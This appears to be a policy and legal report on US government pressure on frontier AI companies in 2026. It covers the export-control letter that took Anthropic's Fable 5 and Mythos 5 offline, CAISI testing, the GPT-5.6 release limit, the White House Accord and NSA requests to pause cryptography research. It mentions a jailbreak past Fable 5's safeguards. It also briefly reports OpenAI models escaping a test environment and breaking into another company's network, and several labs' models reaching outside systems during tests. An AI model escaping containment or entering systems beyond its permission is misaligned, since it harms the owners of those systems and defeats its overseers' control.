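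The dates show how fast these regulators acted, but not how many images Grok was still producing. A daily count of the images in Grok's public replies would show whether the abuse fell after a letter, a block or a software change, though it would miss images that people made privately in xAI's separate app.

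## The export-control letter that took two frontier models offline, June 2026

American states had no power to block Grok quickly, but in June 2026 the federal government used export law to act quickly against Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter that was binding on receipt and threatened criminal penalties. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for customers everywhere. No court has ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

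### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which they need a licence, so every exporter can look up the same rules.

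With an is-informed letter, BIS can require one company to get an export licence without changing the list. Its regulations already require a licence for any export that it has warned an exporter about on certain grounds, so it doesn't have to propose a rule or take comments. BIS can also keep the letter confidential. A competitor with a similar product can carry on selling and may never learn that the letter exists.

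Earlier letters went to chip exporters including Nvidia, which received some about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader, public restrictions. In those cases, BIS singles out one company only until the rule is ready. Commerce followed its letter to Anthropic with private negotiations and two more letters.

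Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, showing controlled blueprints to a French engineer in California counts as exporting them to France. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

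### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

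Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way past some of the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern.

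| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells senior officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | Commerce allows more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 |
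| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The letter, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes these terms from a copy of the letter. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

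Under the letter's terms, American citizens and permanent residents could have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship information, which might let it comply with another such order without cutting off Americans.

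Accounts of the 90-minute deadline differ. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and HSF Kramer both describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the government's directive. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) ties it to a 1 pm phone call, more than four hours before the letter. The Axios version fits the other evidence better. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, the company took more than four and a half hours after the letter to withdraw the models, and nobody has reported a penalty for that delay. The 90-minute figure comes from people on Anthropic's side.

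Before the letter became public, Just Security had correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers exports that risk reaching certain countries' military intelligence services. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

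Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about whether Lutnick had given a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), carried by the Miami Herald, that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lutnick had apparently named the kind of risk the regulation requires without giving any facts to support it. Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details.

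### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, gave the government's account on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. An official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Officials also told Fox Business that the bypass had opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

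Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It said the bypass was narrow, had turned up a few minor and already known software flaws, and gave attackers no more than other public models already offered. Before the release, the company had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. Someone close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. A source told Axios only that officials knew the release date and did not object.

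Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic on 12 June to take Fable 5 down and that the company left it running, but they disagree about what officials offered and explained. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic say the first call came without warning or details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same conversation, in which Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and officials heard a refusal. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, which weakens the company's complaint about missing details.

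The published evidence on the seriousness of the bypass favours Anthropic. The company later found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or people it consulted, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

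Even if officials approved the launch on Tuesday, as Anthropic says, they could reasonably have changed their minds on Friday, because testing before release can't find every bypass. But Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that testers would probably find more bypasses, and that it aimed to keep them narrow or expensive to produce. If officials approved the release on those terms, one narrow bypass was a poor reason to reverse their decision.

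Officials had other grounds for distrust. In the spring the government approved 111 organisations for access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model, and the company then added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Other press accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, according to a source close to it. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the bypass may have given officials an opportunity to take a step some of them already wanted.

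### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no AI developer can provide.

Ten days later, on 26 June, Commerce settled for much less. In a letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls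 on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the technology, because Mythos 5 went only to customers the government had approved. It is harder to explain if they were mainly worried about the bypass, which concerned Fable 5's safeguards, because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass.

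By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

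This result is awkward for the government, because Commerce's testers apparently thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly justified the order. The new classifier also doesn't solve the larger problem, since somebody may still find a different bypass. Either officials had decided that the original risk was smaller than they had feared, or they cared as much about Anthropic's future cooperation as about the flaw. Lutnick's public explanation suggests the second. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

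In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers, who represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, point out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. FDA's closeout letter to WHOOP was also conditional, but FDA had at least published a wellness policy.

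The matter lasted 18 days from the first letter to the last, compared with 338 days for WHOOP's. Wu had said that officials could withdraw a threat quickly, and Commerce did withdraw its order quickly. But Anthropic could not safely refuse and wait, as WHOOP had done, because the letter threatened criminal penalties.

During the 18-day suspension, Anthropic lost sales of its newest product, weeks after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing. Customers had no warning, and foreign governments and companies that used the models had no say. Five senators later wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI lab already under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. Other news could also have moved the price.

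### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Anthropic's customers send questions to a server over the internet and get answers back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay with Anthropic and its cloud providers. The order is lawful only if giving a foreign customer this kind of access counts as an export.

BIS had long suggested that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. It took this position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. The deemed-export rule also requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 BIS said potential access alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

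In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers see the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. The bill is weak evidence at best, because legislators often pass bills to confirm powers an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 doesn't determine what a 2018 law means.

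Commerce has three possible answers. One is that access gradually hands over the technology, because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat handing over that version as a deemed export.

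Another argument is that a model's answers might be exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer telling a foreign user how to build one might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this theory could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed how reliable the filters were. Lutnick's letter also controlled the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone build.

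Commerce's argument is strongest for the smallest group, the foreign employees who work directly with the weights and probably do receive technology. A control on weights alone would have affected them but not ordinary users, and Rozenshtein warned that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In May 2025, the Trump administration had also abandoned a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the control list.

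Even if using a model is an export, neither provision that Lutnick cited fits the whole order. Section 744.22 allows an is-informed letter, but it concerns military intelligence users from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, and the order covered a nurse in Norway and a law firm in Canada. Section 4817 has no such list and allows Commerce to act by informing a single company. But four members of the House argued that the government must first identify an emerging technology through an interagency process with public notice.

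There is a fair practical argument for the order, though it doesn't supply the missing legal authority. Online accounts are easy to fake, and an intelligence officer in Moscow can pose as a user in Norway, so a ban limited to a few countries might achieve little. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities gives the fear of diversion a factual basis.

Criticism of the order grew as more details became known. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, found its legal basis at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Fortune that it stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented in treating both a model and access to it as subject to export controls.

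### Review inside the government

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications alongside Commerce, but no such review took place before the letter to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that none was required because is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licences (S&P Global, 2026).

Kessler's answer is probably right about is-informed letters in general, which are useful because they are fast, but it doesn't address the separate section 4817 process that the House members had raised. Skipping other departments also removed a check on the facts. Kessler denied that Commerce had acted because of a phone call and said it had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. When pressed about who did the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did the analysis, Anthropic's account of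 its findings needs explaining. CAISI may have worried about what the model could do and only later judged how well the safeguards contained it.

Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that the industry was now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker didn't come forward. The executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary scheme for testing models before release, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Kessler's reply closely fits Wu's definition of a threat, and it makes the scheme much less voluntary.

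### Courts and Congress

A court challenge would have faced different obstacles from those that defeated the ear-candle makers. Lutnick's letter changed Anthropic's legal duties, so a judge could hardly have called it mere advice. But a statute can bar courts from reviewing an agency action, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that a decision was arbitrary.

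Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the model's answers were informational materials, which a separate law on economic sanctions protects.

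Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Courts usually dismiss disputes that have ended, but they make an exception for events that are too brief to litigate and likely to happen again to the same party. The 18-day order might have qualified, especially since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose it, but no court ruled on the question.

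HSF Kramer's lawyers concluded that negotiating with officials may get faster and better results than suing. That is good advice for a company losing money every day. It also means the companies with the best reason to challenge an order are the least likely to wait for a ruling, so Commerce can use the same disputed theory again.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, seeking the explanation that a court might have required, and asked for answers by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks whether Commerce had evaluated other models against the same standard, whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade them to lift the order.

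Five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials on 3 August, after the controls had ended. They made nine requests, gave the officials 30 days to reply, and wanted companies to be able to rebut the government's evidence and appeal. They also asked how the administration records the changes it informally asks companies to make when refusing could bring export controls (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). Álvarez Ugarte's proposal for public records of private pressure would address much the same concern. Like a warning letter, the senators' letter could not force a reply.

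### Comparable models from other companies

Commerce is not publicly known to have sent a similar letter to any other AI developer, but is-informed letters are confidential, so others may exist. The House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had sent any.

An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because other companies' models had not reached the level set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. This standard is consistent if officials apply it to everyone. It also explains why Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 failed to persuade them. Anthropic was comparing what the bypass had let people do, while officials were comparing what the models could do with all their safeguards bypassed.

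The official's standard would justify close attention to Fable 5. It is a weaker justification for an immediate shutdown, unless officials had evidence that the bypass gave access to those greater abilities. They told Fox Business that it did, and Anthropic says it didn't. If they had no such evidence, they treated a minor flaw in a powerful model more severely than the same flaw in a slightly weaker model that was also widely used.

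OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also faced government pressure, but through a request before a full release rather than an order afterwards. On 26 June it limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request. In July, according to the senators, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The senators' letter mentions no export control in response. The cases are not directly comparable, because cutting off foreign customers would not have prevented an accident during an internal test. Still, that accident affected another company, while Anthropic said it knew of no harm from a bypass of Fable 5.

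Commerce had a more even-handed option. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model a concern and publish a control in its list's temporary category for items without their own entry. Every developer could then check its models against the same threshold. Publishing the control would have taken longer than one day, but BIS could have used it to replace the letter.

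### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some observers suspected that Commerce was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. The government had never applied that label to an American business before, and Anthropic sued.

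Rozenshtein thought that, on Anthropic's account, the June letter looked like an overreaction at best and another step in a vindictive campaign at worst. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, did little to dispel that idea when he celebrated the export controls in a post saying that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Officials blamed the company's behaviour that week. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the problem should be easy to solve.

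Two courts have considered the supply chain label, though neither ruled on the export letter. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label while a case was pending and emphasised that it would not lightly override national security judgments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 27 August Judge Lin, of a federal district court, ruled that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. The judge found that the government's own use of Mythos in sensitive work was inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

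In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, that the judge gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand of an essential supplier. That objection concerns contracts and does not apply to a model sold to the public.

The August ruling makes it easier to believe that the June letter was retaliation, because it found that the administration had punished Anthropic a few months before the letter. But a different department sent the letter, after one of Anthropic's own investors complained. Officials were also worried about foreign access to Mythos, a security concern unrelated to the Pentagon contract. The department withdrew the letter within three weeks, and a campaign to ruin the company would probably have lasted longer.

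The quarrel may have had a less deliberate effect, leaving officials with little patience for Anthropic's objections. People told Bloomberg, in a story that Fortune (2026) carried, that Amodei took a hands-off role in the later talks and that this reduced friction. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick instead, and Lutnick addressed both letters easing the controls to Brown. If the change of negotiator helped restore the models, personal relations affected the outcome, whatever the technical evidence. Officials' messages from 11 and 12 June would show how much, but Legion's lawsuit, the most likely way for outsiders to obtain them, ended before any judge could order their release.

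## Voluntary testing and private requests to frontier AI companies, May to December 2026

Federal officials got most of what they wanted from the leading AI companies in 2026 by asking, although Commerce used a binding order to take Anthropic's models offline. Between May and December, companies let the government test unreleased models, limited a launch, paused a line of research and promised to hire auditors. They would have faced no legal penalty for refusing.

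### The CAISI agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

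The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and seemed likely to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but the institute kept testing models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

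CAISI tests models for abilities and risks that bear on national security. Companies often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model with its safeguards on may refuse to write a cyberattack even if it could write one. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

The figure of 40 shows that companies gave officials access. NIST did not report how many models companies fixed, delayed or dropped after an evaluation, so the figure doesn't show what the testing changed.

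### Whether officials could require a test

The new agreements came a day after press reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance before release. On 5 May Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argued that the president probably had no power to require such clearance. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined three laws that might give him that power and quickly dismissed two, on economic emergencies and on communications, because a court would have to stretch either one to cover a review of AI models.

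Ball and Frazier discussed the Defense Production Act of 1950 at greater length. Biden used the Act in 2023 to require AI testing, in an order that Trump later rescinded. One part of the Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. Another lets the government pay for the production of critical goods. A third lets officials question companies and inspect their books, records and property, usually to find weak points in military supply chains. Ball and Frazier concluded that none of these powers fits an order to hand over a model for vetting. Their argument about the third relies more on how officials have normally used the power than on its wording, so a determined administration might still have tried to use it.

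Their list did not include export law, which Commerce used five weeks later to take two models offline without claiming any power to vet them first.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative that would need no new law. Companies would let CAISI test a model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before general release, using published evaluations. If CAISI found a serious danger, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. CISA could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help state governments, companies and others find and repair weaknesses before the model came out.

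Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree because a cyberattack by a model that had not gone through federal testing would be a public disaster for its maker, and because cooperation was the best way to keep a compulsory system "off the table". The second reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, since a company that accepted their view of the law would have little to fear from a compulsory system unless Congress created one.

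### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after the White House pulled an earlier version just before its planned release. That version would reportedly have given the government 90 days with each model, and some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI". Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out.

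The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director uses the test results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get early access. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has only a consulting role.

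The 30-day limit covers only the period before a company releases the model to trusted partners. The order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, so a model could pass its government review on time and still wait months for public release.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as "voluntary in form" but stressed the extensive process it created for reviewing models before release. Meta had no testing agreement, and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in late June that the White House was pressing it to submit models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

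A week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while agencies put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. They said some in the administration thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. CAISI was to keep testing for the government's own use.

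Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish again where possible. He argued that its reports had helped American businesses avoid Chinese models with serious security flaws, such as DeepSeek's (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The pause in publication also weakened a check on American companies. For example, when Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for its safeguards, outsiders had no CAISI report to compare with the company's account.

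### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In late June, less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

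An unnamed source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Neither office regulates companies. The article cites no legal authority for the request, and the June order gave none, because its framework did not yet exist and its text ruled out compulsory clearance. The source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos, and that the government now handled all models of that strength this way.

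Sam Altman confirmed the limited release in a memo to OpenAI's employees, The Information reported. Altman wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". Axios reported no date by which officials had promised to decide.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI was free to refuse. Wu would have called this a private threat only if an official had warned of a consequence, and Axios's account mentions no warning. OpenAI had been showing officials the model since before the Anthropic order. But Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 that week with Lutnick, who had just forced a rival's models offline and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved this one. Altman could see the risk of refusing without an explicit warning.

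### A framework that only some companies have seen

White House staff presented the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August, 63 days after the order. The administration had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

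Public knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people whom the government or companies briefed. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the model itself private), have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. Officials from several agencies conduct the review together. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access.

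That last condition could burden AI companies, which use their unreleased models for their own work, but it also addresses a real danger. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible for OpenAI's July break-in, and that earlier proposals for regulating AI often ignored companies' internal use. If officials had issued a public rule, they would have had to explain how they weighed the burden against the danger.

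The vague definitions give officials wide discretion. A developer can ask whether its model is covered but can't work out the answer beforehand, so it can't plan a launch date with confidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation, a research group, proposed that federally funded research centres with cleared staff check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres' checks would take time, which matters in a 30-day review, but the centres already work with classified material and don't depend on AI companies for funding. Publishing the criteria would cost very little.

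### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Unlike the August framework, the accord is public, and Trump posted it on social media. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gained access to outside systems during tests.

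According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that track a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
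- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law, but it contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory duties. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

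The administration added deadlines two months later. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

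The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since from January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord does not require it to report to the government or the public. In December 2025, the state attorneys general had asked for audits that regulators could review.

A voluntary promise can also gain some legal force once a company makes it in public, because the FTC or a state could treat a false claim about an audit as deception. A company that dropped its auditor and said nothing about it would be much harder to pursue.

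### Requests to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects banking, messaging and most other internet traffic with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. By the summer of 2026, AI models were getting better at this kind of mathematics faster than their makers had expected. According to Axios's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (6 December, reposted on LessWrong by interstice, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and CAISI about this progress. The companies had not broken the encryption in use but thought they might be able to with enough computing power.

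The NSA then asked the companies to pause their work. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's nearly stopped in November. On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused, without giving a precise start date. Three days later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

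On 2 December the NSA publicly warned that some widely used encryption was weaker than people had believed. Axios reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also said they were restricting their own and their customers' use of models to find such weaknesses. Press accounts reported a pause in research, but the statement did not announce one.

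Reuters' two sources said the NSA was considering much tighter controls. The agency might require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses, and insist on seeing significant findings first. It had shared these proposals with companies. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant the proposals as formal requirements, which companies they would cover, or who would enforce them.

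One source said some foreign cryptographers feared that, under a clearance requirement, the government would classify their work and bar them from seeing it. The last comparable American controls on encryption, in the 1990s, failed.

On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Altman said that officials were right to make decisions about code-breaking research because the government had such a strong interest in encryption. His remarks support the sources' account of a government request, though they don't confirm the dates. They also make a legal challenge less likely. A request to stop mathematical research comes closer to suppressing speech than a request to change a product, so a researcher who felt threatened might have an argument under *Vullo*. But a judge would need evidence of what officials had said, and the company that holds that evidence has no dispute with the officials.

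### Models that the government held back in private

Axios's article of 6 December also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". It said the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name the models, the companies, the dates or a source.

Three known cases could account for most of the "several". The administration had pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the request about GPT-5.6 was already public. But there are probably other cases, because "rejected" doesn't fit any of these three well and Axios was describing a process that the public had not seen.

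If officials did reject a model, it is unclear what the rejection meant, because the June order gives nobody the power to refuse permission for a release. The developer might have withdrawn the model because the NSA showed it a serious flaw, as testing is meant to do, or because it feared receiving a letter like Anthropic's. In either case, outsiders would see only that the model never appeared, and might take that for an ordinary delay.

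### The case for and against asking in private

Cairncross made the administration's argument for informal methods at a security conference in August. He said regulations would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours" after going through the usual process. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

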